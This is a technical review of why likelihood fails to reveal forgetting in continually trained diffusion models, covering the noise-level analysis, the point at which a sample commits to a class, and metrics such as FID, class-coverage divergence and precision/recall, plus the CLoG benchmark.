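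The networks had never seen a digit, so a good likelihood on old data after later training may reflect only what the network learned from the new data. Scoring the old data with a model trained only on the new task would show how much of the likelihood does not depend on training on the old task. The effect appears when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data, so it is less likely to hide forgetting in a model that moves from photographs to digits.

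*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to the case of missing classes. It trained five diffusion models on CIFAR-10, leaving two of the ten classes out of each model's training data. The average denoising loss of these models was 0.0289, against 0.0284 for models trained on all ten classes, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 on each figure. Their average FID was 9.65, against 4.79. It would have been hard to tell from the loss that a fifth of the classes were missing, even though FID doubled. These models never learned the missing classes, rather than forgetting them, but the loss is a poor indicator of missing classes in both cases.

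### Good samples with a poor likelihood

A model can also produce good samples and have a poor likelihood. Theis and colleagues describe a model that generates samples by adding imperceptible noise to stored training images. The samples look perfect, but the model assigns almost no probability to new images, so its test likelihood is very poor. They then build a mixture that draws 99% of its samples from this model and 1% from an ordinary density model. The samples look real 99% of the time, and the mixture's likelihood is within 4.61 nats of the ordinary model's. Almost any likelihood is therefore compatible with good or bad samples, and they conclude that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent in high dimensions.

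Equal-weight experience replay, in the experiment of Zając and colleagues, resembles the lookup table. It worsened likelihood on MNIST by 0.72 BPD, which is about 390 nats per image under the same assumption about size. The old digits stayed plausible, and the loss came from overfitting the stored images, although a naive reading of the mixture bound would permit an old share of 10 to the minus 170 for a loss of that size. Converting BPD to nats shows that a change is larger than it looks, but likelihood is still not a test of forgetting, since this model kept its digits while the one that lost only 54 nats did not.

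Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) object in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* that likelihood combines different failures into one uninterpretable number. They measure realism, variety and copying separately.

### BPD and FID in recent diffusion models

Arguments from mixtures and lookup tables might be true and still irrelevant to well-trained models. Measurements on recent diffusion models suggest that they are relevant. Esfandiari and colleagues combined two pretrained models in one sampler. EDM, which its makers tuned for image quality, handles the noisier part of the process, and VDM takes over once the noise falls below a chosen level. The switch point runs from 0, where the image is clean, to 1, where it is almost pure noise, so a higher value gives VDM more of the work. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

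| Switch point | BPD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EDM alone | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 0.3 | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| 0.7 | 2.63 | 6.86 |
| 0.83 | 2.64 | 7.73 |
| VDM alone | 2.64 | 9.37 |

Moving from EDM alone to a switch at 0.3 improves the likelihood by 0.58 BPD, or more than 1,200 nats per image, without changing FID. Moving the switch from 0.3 to 0.83 nearly quadruples FID but changes BPD by only 0.01. The two scores respond to different noise levels, which helps explain how a diffusion model can forget with little change in likelihood. The separation was less clear on a downsampled version of ImageNet, where a switch at 0.5 matched VDM's likelihood and gave a better FID (6.58) than either model alone.

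The choice of training weights can have an even larger effect. Shen and colleagues report that W-PCDM scores 2.35 BPD with an FID of 6.23 when trained with VDM's weights, and 10.31 BPD with an FID of 2.42 when trained with EDM's. The version trained with EDM's weights has the better FID, but its likelihood is worse than that of a model that assigns equal probability to every 8-bit pixel value, which would score exactly 8 BPD.

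Razafindralambo and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks at each denoising step. This slightly reduced the denoising loss and improved the likelihood, but the FID on CIFAR-10 was worse, at 4.98 against 4.79 for a typical single network. They also followed one network through 200,000 training steps. Its validation loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, while FID kept improving. Stopping at the plateau would have missed much of the gain in image quality. Likewise, a flat loss during later training is weak evidence that image quality has held.

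Likelihood and sample quality do not always conflict. The W-PCDM version with the best likelihood in Shen and colleagues' table also has a better FID than several models with worse likelihoods. Esfandiari and colleagues cite a model that reached 2.43 BPD and an FID of 1.87 with the help of extra training losses and data augmentation. Theis and colleagues mention earlier work in which models with higher likelihoods were better at fooling human observers, though it used small image patches and only models trained to maximise likelihood. Pynadath and colleagues, writing about text, accept likelihood as a useful guide to the potential of larger models that will get further training. The two measures may well improve together within one family of models trained the same way. Sequential finetuning breaks that condition, because the new loss leaves out the data on which the old likelihood is measured.

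Likelihood does not track quality even when used to rank individual images. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes ranking 12,000 generated ImageNet images by likelihood, measured in bits per dimension (BPD). The most likely images were simple ones with clean backgrounds, and they were not necessarily better.

### Where likelihood is still the right score

Likelihood is still a valid measure, and compression depends on it directly. An increase of 0.10 BPD on a 784-pixel digit adds about 78 bits, or ten bytes, to a file of roughly 200 bytes. Someone who uses the model to compress old digits gets files about 5% larger, whether or not the model can still generate those digits. Practical coders come close to the theoretical figure. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues list VDM at 2.65 BPD by likelihood and 2.72 BPD in an actual compression test.

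Denoising, filling in missing parts and classification can survive too, and Theis and colleagues show why. Give the mixture model an item x and ask it to predict something about x, such as a label or some missing pixels. Its answer blends the answers of the old component p and the other component r, and the weight on the old one is

1 / (1 + (1 − w) r(x) / (w p(x)))

Suppose only one sample in a million is old, but p gives a particular old digit 100 nats more log-likelihood than r does. The small w reduces that advantage by only 13.8 nats, to about 86, so p still determines almost the whole answer. Such a model would almost never generate an old digit from scratch, yet it could denoise or complete one almost as well as before. Tests that start from real old images, including likelihood and denoising tests, can therefore give good results for a model that no longer generates such images.

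## Which denoising steps forget, and why they count for little

Almost all of a diffusion model's likelihood comes from the low-noise steps, which clean up detail. The high-noise steps determine what the picture shows. In the models that Zając and colleagues finetuned, the low-noise steps still worked on digits from earlier tasks, but the high-noise steps did not. This failure hardly affects the likelihood because the high-noise steps contribute so little to it.

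### The bound as a sum over timesteps

Ho and colleagues write the variational bound on the negative log-likelihood as

−log p(x_0) ≤ L_0 + L_1 + … + L_(T−1) + L_T

L_T is nearly zero, and L_0 is the loss for the last denoising step. Each term in between is a weight times the squared error in the predicted noise.

An error in the predicted noise is also an error in the predicted picture. DDIM's formula turns the network's noise estimate into an estimate of the clean image, x0_hat, and the same formula with the true noise gives the true image x_0. Subtracting one from the other cancels x_t, and squaring the result gives

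|| eps − eps_net ||² = SNR_t × || x_0 − x0_hat ||²

Since the SNR falls from about 33 at timestep 50 to 0.007 at timestep 700, the same error in the predicted picture produces a noise error nearly 5,000 times larger at step 50 than at step 700. At step 700 the input is almost entirely noise, so a network can get the noise nearly right by copying its input, even if the picture it predicts is wrong.

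The weights in the bound widen the difference. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Diffusion Models*, show that each middle term simplifies to

L_(t−1) = ½ × (SNR_(t−1) − SNR_t) × || x_0 − x0_hat ||²

This holds exactly for one standard choice of the sampler's noise variance, and the other common choice gives almost the same value at high noise. The same error in the picture is weighted more than 12,000 times as heavily at step 50 as at step 700.

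The differences in SNR also add up neatly. If the squared image error is E at every step beyond t, the intermediate SNRs cancel and the total cost is about ½ × SNR_t × E. Take E = 200 for a 28 × 28 digit with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, which means a typical pixel is off by a quarter of the range from black to white. All the steps beyond 700 together then cost ½ × 0.007 × 200 = 0.7 nats. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

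| Squared error of 200 at every step beyond | SNR at that step | Cost in nats | Cost in BPD, D = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.007 | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| 600 | 0.027 | 2.7 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.085 | 8.5 | 0.016 |
| 400 | 0.24 | 24 | 0.045 |
| 300 | 0.66 | 66 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 193 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 871 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 33.5 | 3,350 | 6.2 |

The value of 200 is illustrative, but no value would make the noisiest steps contribute much. If the network predicted white for every black pixel and black for every white one, the squared error would be 3,136, and the steps beyond 700 would still add only 11 nats, or 0.02 BPD.

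With infinitely many steps, the sum becomes an integral. Kingma and colleagues show that, apart from the two end terms, the bound is half the area under a curve of squared image error against SNR. The schedule therefore affects the bound only through the SNR at its two ends. A different schedule changes the step number at which a given SNR occurs, but not how much an error at that SNR adds to the bound.

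Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, prove an exact version. For images with whole-number pixels,

−log P(x) = ½ × ∫ from 0 to ∞ of (squared image error of the ideal denoiser at that SNR) d(SNR)

A trained network's average error is never smaller than the ideal network's, so the same area computed with a trained network is again an upper bound on the average negative log-likelihood.

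The area shows where the likelihood comes from. Under the linear schedule, the SNR falls from 9,999 at step 1 to about 530 at step 10, so the first ten of the thousand steps span about 95% of the SNR axis. The last 300 steps span less than a millionth of it.

### Where a trained model spends its bits

Errors are larger at high noise, which partly offsets these weights, so the actual split has to be measured on trained models. Ho and colleagues measured it for their best CIFAR-10 model, which has a total of 3.75 BPD. As the model went from pure noise towards the clean image, they recorded the bits used so far and the typical pixel error of the image predicted at that point. The nats and shares here are calculated from their figures.

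| Steps covered | BPD so far | Nats per image | Share of total | Pixel error (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to about 700 | 0.00081 | 1.7 | 0.02% | 54 |
| 1,000 to about 500 | 0.0072 | 15 | 0.2% | 38 |
| 1,000 to about 300 | 0.029 | 61 | 0.8% | 24 |
| 1,000 to about 100 | 0.12 | 255 | 3% | 12 |
| All but the last cleaning step | 1.78 | 3,781 | 47% | 0.95 |

The last denoising step accounts for the remaining 1.97 BPD. By then the predicted picture is already within about one brightness level of the original, so, as Ho and colleagues point out, more than half of the code length describes detail that nobody can see. Putting the pixel error at step 700 into the formula ½ × SNR × E gives about 1.9 nats for the steps beyond it, close to the measured 1.7.

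Deja, Trzciński and colleagues (2022), in *On Analyzing Generative and Denoising Capabilities of Diffusion-based Deep Generative Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 model on the variational bound itself and found the loss even more concentrated in a few steps. The first step accounted for 75% of the loss, compared with 53% for Ho and colleagues, and the first 1% of steps accounted for more than 90%. The first step's share evidently varies between models, but in both cases a small fraction of the steps determines nearly the whole score. Deja and colleagues conclude that training on the bound mostly optimises the network for the first few steps. The terms for the noisiest 90% of steps became very small within the first 2% of training.

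Kingma and colleagues designed their network for good likelihoods. Likelihood depends on fine detail and exact pixel values, so they added inputs that amplify tiny differences in those values, which greatly improved their scores. They contrast this with work on image quality, where coarse patterns and overall coherence matter more.

### Low-noise denoising works on unfamiliar images

If the low-noise steps contribute most of the BPD, then BPD on old data stays good as long as those steps still work on that data. They might, because removing a little noise from a picture may not require having trained on pictures of that kind.

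Deja and colleagues tested this on a model trained only on CIFAR-10. They added noise to images up to a chosen step, used the model to remove it, and measured the average pixel error on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of face photographs. For roughly the first 10% of steps, the errors on the two datasets were nearly the same. Beyond that, the error grew faster on the faces. They describe a diffusion model as a "denoiser" covering the low-noise steps and a "generator" covering the rest, with a fluid boundary between them.

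In a second experiment, Deja and colleagues separated the two parts by replacing about the last 100 sampling steps with a separate network that removes the remaining noise in a single pass. On CelebA, FID rose from 6.1 for the ordinary diffusion model to 17.0 with a denoiser trained on faces, and to 25.6 with a denoiser trained only on ImageNet. Switching from the face denoiser to the ImageNet one lowered precision from 66 to 44 but barely changed recall (31 against 29). A denoiser trained on other images could thus finish the faces that the generator had started, making them less realistic but not much less varied.

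Low-noise denoising transfers well between tasks, but not perfectly. When Deja and colleagues gave a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 simple drawings with moderate noise, it added details typical of CIFAR-10 photographs. If the new task has very different textures from the old one, low-noise denoising on the old task will probably get somewhat worse too.

### The loss at timesteps 50 and 700

Zając and colleagues looked for the same split in a model that was forgetting. They tracked the bound's terms for timesteps 50 and 700 on task 1 while training on the later tasks. Under sequential finetuning, the loss at timestep 50 stayed almost flat. The loss at timestep 700 became clearly worse, but it is so much smaller than the loss at timestep 50 that BPD barely changed. Equal-weight experience replay did better than finetuning at timestep 700 and worse at timestep 50, where it overfitted its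 stored images.

Two timesteps out of a thousand are a small sample, but the total BPD independently supports the first result. *Diffusion Tuning* (2024) derives that a perfectly trained denoiser predicts the average of the clean training images, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced the noisy input. If the training set contains only new digits, so does this average, and the denoiser would turn even a slightly grainy old digit into a new one. With a squared error of 200, making that mistake at every step beyond 50 would add 3,350 nats, or 6.2 BPD. Zając and colleagues measured BPD-forgetting of only 0.10 on MNIST, so their finetuned networks were clearly not doing this. The networks could still denoise slightly noisy old digits because they generalise, although the new task's loss does not require them to.

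Kong and colleagues offer a partial reason why denoising at low noise generalises. As the noise approaches zero, a linear denoiser is good enough, and it depends only on the data's mean and covariance. The network can therefore remove low levels of noise without storing anything specific to a class.

At high noise, by contrast, the input gives almost no clue about the underlying image, so the ideal prediction is close to an average over the whole training set. Changing the training set changes that average, so gradient descent on the new task pushes the model away from its old predictions at high noise, even though an old digit would still be recognisable from the input at low noise.

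The damage at step 700 cannot fully explain the lost digits, however. If finetuning had ruined only the steps beyond 700, adding 0.7 nats to the loss, and the remaining steps modeled the old data perfectly, the guarantee exp(−KL) from the previous section would put at least half of the samples in the old classes. Real models start with a much larger divergence, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them, but the calculation suggests that the harmful damage extends to lower noise. A rise of 0.10 BPD, or about 54 nats, is large enough to allow this, since it would correspond to an extra squared error of 200 at every step beyond about 320.

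### When a model commits to a class

Physicists call the point at which a sampling run settles on one kind of picture "symmetry breaking" or "speciation". Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, illustrate it with a dataset of two numbers, −1 and 1. Early in sampling, the process behaves like a ball in a valley whose lowest point is at zero, so a random push to either side dies away and doesn't affect the result. Once sqrt(abar_t) exceeds about 0.64, the centre becomes a ridge between two valleys, and a small push decides which number comes out. Later pushes can't easily move the ball back over the ridge.

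They found signs of the same behaviour in models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. They started the sampler later than step 1,000, still from pure noise. FID barely changed as they moved the start later, and sometimes improved, until a critical point beyond which it worsened sharply. With only ten sampling steps on 64 × 64 faces, starting at step 400 from noise with a fitted mean and covariance gave an FID of 23.79, compared with 36.66 for the usual start at 900. The noisiest steps evidently add very little beyond what a simple Gaussian can supply.

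Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, predict the moment of commitment from the data. Two distinct classes usually produce one direction in which the images vary most, and the variance in that direction is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, written Λ. After noising, the variance from the data in that direction is Λ × abar_t, and the variance from the noise is 1 − abar_t. When the second is comparable to the first, noise blurs the two classes together. Biroli and colleagues set the transition at

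Λ × abar_t = 1

They then checked the prediction with a cloning test. They ran the sampler down to step t, made two copies of the noisy image, finished each with fresh random noise, and used a classifier to see whether both ended up in the same class. At very high noise the copies agreed half the time, as chance would predict, and at low noise they always agreed. The change happened near the predicted point on five sets of images with two classes each. Converting their values of Λ to timesteps on the linear schedule gives:

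| Two-class image set | Λ | Approximate timestep of commitment | SNR there |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 | 3.05 | 330 | 0.49 |
| MNIST | 7.66 | 450 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 12.11 | 495 | 0.090 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.72 | 525 | 0.064 |
| LSUN scenes, 64 × 64 | 60.52 | 635 | 0.017 |

The commitment is gradual in images this small, so these are the centres of fairly wide windows. Ho and colleagues saw something similar in larger, 256 × 256 pictures of faces. Samples that shared a noisy image at step 1,000 differed greatly, while samples that shared one at step 750 had the same gender, hair colour, pose and expression, although those attributes weren't visible in the noise.

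Given these timesteps, the decisive part of sampling contributes little to likelihood. For MNIST, an error of 200 at every step from pure noise to the commitment point adds ½ × 0.15 × 200 = 15 nats, or 0.03 BPD, to the negative log-likelihood. By the mixture bound, an increase of that size would allow the old share to fall to about three in ten million. For CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues measured a total contribution of 15 nats, or 0.007 BPD, from the steps between pure noise and step 500. If finetuning doubled every squared error in that range, BPD would rise from 3.75 to about 3.76.

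Larger images make BPD even less informative. Biroli and colleagues expect Λ to grow in proportion to the number of pixel values, and in their two ImageNet sets, four times as many values gave almost exactly four times the Λ. The SNR at commitment therefore shrinks about as fast as the squared image error grows, so forgetting adds roughly the same number of nats, which BPD divides by a larger D. This scaling is derived from their formula, and no one in these experiments measured forgetting at different resolutions.

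The noise level at which a sample's class is settled also depends on what the classes are. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) describes experiments by Sclocchi and colleagues in which models of natural images went through a series of transitions, with broad categories separating at higher noise than finer features. A model that moves from animals to buildings could therefore lose the ability to generate animals through errors at very high noise, which barely affect the likelihood. If it lost one breed of dog to another, the errors would probably occur at lower noise, where they might change the likelihood more.

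The transition can be defined in more than one way. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes the time at which a run commits to a class from the time at which separate valleys appear. The latter can itself be defined in two ways, since new valleys can form while the central one is still stable. The commitment time is the useful definition for judging forgetting, because the cloning test measures it directly.

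### Sampling after the model has forgotten

Put together, these results suggest how the finetuned MNIST model turns a request for an old digit into a clean new one.

The sampler starts with pure noise and the old task's number. For the first few hundred steps, the network predicts a blurry average picture. Finetuning has moved this average towards the new digits, but this shift has little effect on the final image at this stage.

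Around the middle of the schedule, a model that had not forgotten would begin to favour particular digits from the requested task, but the finetuned network's predictions resemble digits from the new task. The sampler uses each prediction to build the next noisy image, which therefore contains a faint trace of a new-task digit. That trace makes the next prediction resemble a new-task digit even more. After a few hundred steps, the image shows a clear digit from the new task.

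The low-noise steps now receive a grainy new digit and clean it up well. They could have cleaned up an old digit too, but the sampler never gives them one.

In the likelihood test, errors add up but don't compound as they do in sampling. For each term of the bound, the test adds the right amount of noise to a real digit from an earlier task, and the model makes a single prediction. A mistake at step 450 has no effect on the input at step 449, because the test makes that input from the real digit again.

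Biroli and colleagues predicted this type of failure, although they did not study forgetting. They warn that a network that departs from the exact solution early in sampling may produce realistic images in the wrong proportions. Sequential finetuning on MNIST is an extreme case, in which the proportion of old digits falls almost to zero.

### What remains inference

The division of the bound and the relation between the two errors are mathematical results that hold for any diffusion model with Gaussian noise. The evidence that the high-noise steps forget, however, comes from two loss curves in one small experiment. Zając and colleagues did not report the loss near step 450, where the class of an MNIST sample is determined, and they did not switch between the old and finetuned networks partway through sampling. If using the old network for the high-noise steps and the finetuned one for the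 rest brought back the old digits, that would confirm the explanation.

The commitment times also come from models without class labels. Zając and colleagues gave their models the task number, which should narrow the choice from the first step. The important damage may then be to how the network responds to that number, and it may matter at higher noise than the commitment times suggest. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) tracks how strongly memorised prompts steer the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.4, and similarly hypothesises that the steps before speciation are the important ones when a prompt guides the sampler.

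Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, adds and removes noise in a compressed code, and a separate decoder turns the denoised code into an image. The relation between noise error and prediction error applies to codes as well as pixels. But compression discards much of the invisible detail that dominates BPD in pixel models, so the low-noise steps could account for a smaller share of the bound, and forgetting might be easier to detect from the bound.

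Work on deliberately removing concepts from such models suggests that content still depends on particular steps. *SPARE* (2026) reports that sampling runs for a concept and for its replacement diverge within limited ranges of timesteps. It associates high noise with layout and low noise with style, and looks for the point after which switching the prompt no longer changes the concept. For some styles, training only on the high-noise range removed the style better than training on all steps, and training only on the low-noise range worked worst. This is only indirect evidence about accidental forgetting, where the training data, rather than the experimenter, determine what the model loses.

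Flow matching trains a network to predict which direction to move from noise towards data, usually with no randomness during sampling. Biroli and colleagues argue that their commitment times also apply to flow-based samplers, because the times depend only on how the noised data are distributed. But flow models usually calculate likelihood by following an image along its whole path to noise and adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes space, as Kong and colleagues describe for an earlier method. An error at high noise then has no fixed SNR weight, so the figure of 0.7 nats does not apply to them.

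Discrete diffusion models, which corrupt symbols instead of adding Gaussian noise, have no such SNR formula either. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the cloning test to them. The test can at least locate the steps that determine the class, which can then be checked for forgetting.

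## How to test whether earlier data can still be generated

A test for forgetting has to evaluate samples generated from noise, because a model that has stopped producing old digits may still denoise them well. It also needs more than one score, since scores of the same samples often disagree, and the way they disagree helps show how the model has degraded.

### The procedure

1. After each task, save a checkpoint and score it on every task so far. The first score on a task is the reference for all later ones.
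2. Choose the sampler, the number of steps, the random seeds and the number of samples, and keep them for the whole sequence. With DDIM, the same seeds before and after training also give pairs of images to compare by eye.
3. If the model takes a class, task number or prompt as input, request equal numbers of images for every task. If it takes none, sample from the whole model and label the results with a classifier.
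4. Score each earlier task separately, because an average can hide one task that has gone.
5. Measure the denoising loss on held-out images of each earlier task at ten or twenty noise levels, using the same noise for every checkpoint. Plot it as a ratio to the reference checkpoint. The raw bound terms differ so much in size that only the low-noise end would be visible.
6. Run the same tests on a model trained on all the data together and on a plainly finetuned one.

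The two comparison models show how much sample quality could be lost and whether a protective method preserved any of it. Joint training can take much more compute than finetuning. *CLoG* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 4,000 GPU-hours for joint training on a 20-task version of ImageNet, compared with 104 for finetuning. Someone without that much compute can train a separate model on one or two of the earlier tasks, though it won't benefit from the other tasks' data.

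*Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (2023) gives a good example of the procedure for models that take no label. After each of five tasks, Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues generated 10,000 images and compared them with test images from all the classes so far. They then labelled the generated images with a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, which they had trained on real data.

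Scoring tasks separately is awkward for an unconditional model because a classifier has to sort the samples by task first. The FID on an old task then no longer depends on how rare its images have become, and if only 50 of the 10,000 samples come from that task, there are too few to score. The class frequencies are therefore also needed, to measure how often the model still generates images from each task.

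### What each measure catches and misses

FID can't distinguish blurry images from missing classes. Masip and colleagues report these results at the end of training, where the divergence measures how far the generated class frequencies are from the real ones (zero is a perfect match):

| | Fashion-MNIST: FID | Fashion-MNIST: divergence | CIFAR-10: FID | CIFAR-10: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
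| Joint training | 15.5 | 0.08 | 31.9 | 0.12 |
| Finetuning | 68.8 | 4.82 | 55.8 | 1.14 |
| Generative replay | 211.8 | 3.39 | 96.4 | 0.74 |

On both datasets, finetuning has a better FID than generative replay but worse class coverage. The replay models' images had become smooth and blurry, which evidently raises FID more than missing classes do. These FIDs compare the samples with all ten classes at once. For a conditional model, computing FID separately on each earlier task would make the missing classes much harder to overlook.

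The class-coverage score is a KL divergence:

divergence = sum over classes c of p_c × ln(p_c / q_c)

where p_c is the class's share of the real data and q_c its share of the samples. Suppose a model has learned ten equally common classes and now draws 98% of its samples from the last two, with the other 2% spread evenly over the first eight. The divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.49) + 0.8 × ln(0.1/0.0025), or about 2.6.

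If the model never generates class c, q_c is zero and the score is infinite, so q_c needs a small minimum value, and the score depends on the value chosen. For a model that generates only the last two of ten equally common classes, a minimum of one in 10,000 gives a score of about 5.2, and a minimum of one in a million gives 8.9. Swapping p and q keeps the score finite but caps it at ln 10, or 2.3, for ten equally common classes. The 4.82 in the table is above that cap, so Masip and colleagues must have put the real frequencies first.

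Class coverage ignores variety within a class, and it is only as reliable as the classifier. Zhang and colleagues decided against using classifier accuracy in their benchmark because many datasets have no suitable classifier, and because classifiers often mislabel generated images that differ from their training data. A ten-way classifier has to assign one of its ten classes to every image, even an unrecognizable smudge. Looking through fifty samples from each predicted class is a quick way to check for this.

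Precision and recall are meant to measure realism and variety separately. The usual method draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. High precision with low recall can indicate that a model makes realistic images of too few things.

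However, the balls can be far too large. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) distorted 5,000 photographs until the damage was plainly visible, yet precision and recall both stayed at 1.00. Raising k from 1 to 3 raised one image generator's precision from 0.52 to 0.78, so k has to stay fixed too.

Recall can also miss forgetting because of how it is defined. If a model generates only one or two old digits among thousands of new ones, the nearest neighbours of those old digits are distant new digits. The balls around the generated old digits may then be large enough to contain much of the old class, which would count as covered. Computing recall separately for each requested task reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

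Alaa and colleagues point out that precision and recall can both be perfect when a model produces the right kinds of image in the wrong proportions. They propose two other measures. Alpha-precision is the share of generated samples that fall in the smallest region holding a fraction alpha of the real data. Beta-recall is the share of real data that falls in the smallest region holding a fraction beta of the generated data. When these are plotted for every alpha and beta from 0 to 1, both curves are straight lines of slope one only if the two distributions are identical. If an old class had become rare, at least one curve would therefore depart from that line.

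One can also train a classifier on generated images and test it on real ones. It should do badly if the samples lack variety or the details that separate one class from another. Masip and colleagues trained a classifier on each new task and generated samples of the earlier ones. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 50% accuracy with samples from the generative replay model, compared with 17% without samples of earlier tasks and 92% with all the real data.

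Their CIFAR-10 results are stranger. A diffusion model that replayed 100 stored images had an FID of 42.3 and a divergence of 0.25, both much better than finetuning. Yet the classifier trained on its samples reached only 12% accuracy, below the 19% it reached without any samples of earlier tasks. The samples may have had too little variety, but the problem may also lie in the classifier, which learned from labels that its own earlier version had assigned. Training a new classifier at the end, with labels from a fixed network or from the requested classes, would test the generator more cleanly.

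A model that reproduces its training images can do well on every measure so far. One way to look for copies is to find the training image nearest to each sample, then compare that distance with the distance from the training image to its own nearest neighbour in the training set. If the sample is much closer, it may be a copy. Running the same check on held-out real images gives the false-alarm rate, which may be high for digits because handwritten 1s look much alike. For a model trained with experience replay, the search should cover the stored images separately, because the model was trained on them most often. Distances between raw pixels miss copies that have been shifted or recoloured, so repeating the search in feature space is also worthwhile.

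### Objections to FID

Sample size probably affects FID more than most readers of FID tables realise. Vashist and colleagues scored random sets of real ImageNet photographs against the full training set, as if a perfect generator had made them. The FID was 4.13 with 10,000 photographs, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000.

Tests of a single task often have too few images for a reliable FID. The score uses the covariance of 2,048 features, and estimating that covariance reliably requires far more than 2,048 samples (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026, *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*). The MNIST test set contains only about 2,000 images of any two digits. Keeping the sample count fixed makes checkpoints comparable but doesn't remove the bias caused by small samples. One remedy is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the features without fitting a Gaussian.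 *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026), which reports both scores on MNIST, describes KID as free of FID's finite-sample bias.

FID uses features from a network trained on ImageNet, and these can mislead on photographs as well as on digits. Razafindralambo and colleagues summarise several studies that found this problem on data unlike ImageNet. On human faces, for example, FID rated diffusion models lower than people did. For digits, the network that labels samples for class coverage can supply the features instead, but the resulting distances won't be comparable with published FIDs.

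How FID changes also depends on the reference images. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that FID can worsen on widely dispersed datasets even as the samples improve, while trends tend to be more favourable on concentrated datasets. A ten-point increase may therefore mean something different for a task with two similar classes than for one with fifty varied classes. It is safer to compare each task's score with the reference and joint-training scores for that same task.

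FID does not penalize copying. In the test by Vashist and colleagues, 10,000 real photographs, less than 1% of the training set, got a score that would look respectable for a generator. A model that reproduced a large enough replay buffer could score similarly well. Scoring the samples against both training and held-out images may show a gap if the copying is severe, but the nearest-neighbour check is more direct.

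The number of sampling steps affects FID, but the effect seems tolerable in a forgetting test. When Zhang and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 steps on CIFAR-10, finetuning's average FID went from 115.6 to 112.4 to 105.3, while experience replay's stayed near 132. The ranking of the five methods they tested did not change. Guidance, a setting that pushes samples harder towards the requested label, also needs to be held constant. In one comparison in *FeaTok* (2026), guidance improved FID and recall for all ten models but lowered precision for seven.

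Optimising FID directly has produced the most striking evidence against it. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes a set of 512 images that are visual noise but got a better FID than genuine images, because their feature mean and covariance are nearly right. Yang and colleagues used FID as a training loss and reached 0.72 on ImageNet, which is better than the 1.68 that real validation images score. They also found that training on newer feature spaces could produce better-looking images with a worse FID.

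FID is still useful for detecting forgetting despite these objections. Researchers running a forgetting test aren't usually optimising FID, and a rise from 6 to 60 under fixed settings is far larger than any of these effects in the tests above. The objections matter most when methods differ only slightly, or when a blurry model is compared with a clean one that produces the wrong classes.

### Replacements, and what researchers use now

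Yang and colleagues propose a ratio called FDr. For a given feature extractor, it divides the generated images' Fréchet distance from the training set by that of real validation images. FDr^6 averages this ratio over six feature extractors. A value of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training data as real validation images are. The denominator would also be useful in a forgetting test that uses ordinary FID. Computing the FID of real held-out images from each task, using as many images as there are generated samples, shows how much of the score comes from sample size alone.

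Vashist and colleagues prefer Chamfer distance, which uses neither Gaussians nor balls. Its fidelity score is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and its coverage score is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. Both scores average distances measured for individual images, so a tester can list the old images that no longer have a similar sample.

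Chamfer coverage probably isn't sensitive to how common a class is, though. When Vashist and colleagues increased the number of candidate images fivefold, coverage improved only from 10.57 to 9.56. If an old class became five times rarer, coverage might change about as little. Chamfer fidelity also has the copying problem, since an exact copy of a reference image has a distance of zero, the best possible score.

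Changing FID's feature extractor but keeping its Gaussian assumption does not fully solve the problem. *What FID Hides* reproduced its reversal with features from DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images. According to *Cursive* (2026), KID tracks some kinds of worsening damage only weakly, including a collapse in variety. Both works favour ZID, which combines six standardised statistics from two tests of whether two sets of samples share a distribution.

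As of 2026, FID is still the standard metric, and the continual-learning experiments from 2025 and 2026 described earlier rely on it. Work on ImageNet generators has begun to shift to newer scores. *FeaTok* gives its main results in FDr^6 and puts conventional FID, precision and recall in an appendix. The evaluations of FDr and Chamfer distance use ImageNet generators and artificial distortions, not models trained on one task after another. For now it makes sense to report FID for comparison with earlier work, together with class coverage and one of the newer scores.

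### The CLoG benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built eight task sequences for CLoG, short for continual learning of generative models, in an attempt to make results in this field comparable. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each give five tasks of two classes, and ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels gives 20 tasks of 50 classes. Three sequences use more closely related images at 128 × 128 pixels: five tasks of flowers, ten of birds and 14 of cars. In the eighth, a pretrained text-to-image model learns five particular objects, such as a backpack and a bear plushie, from five examples each.

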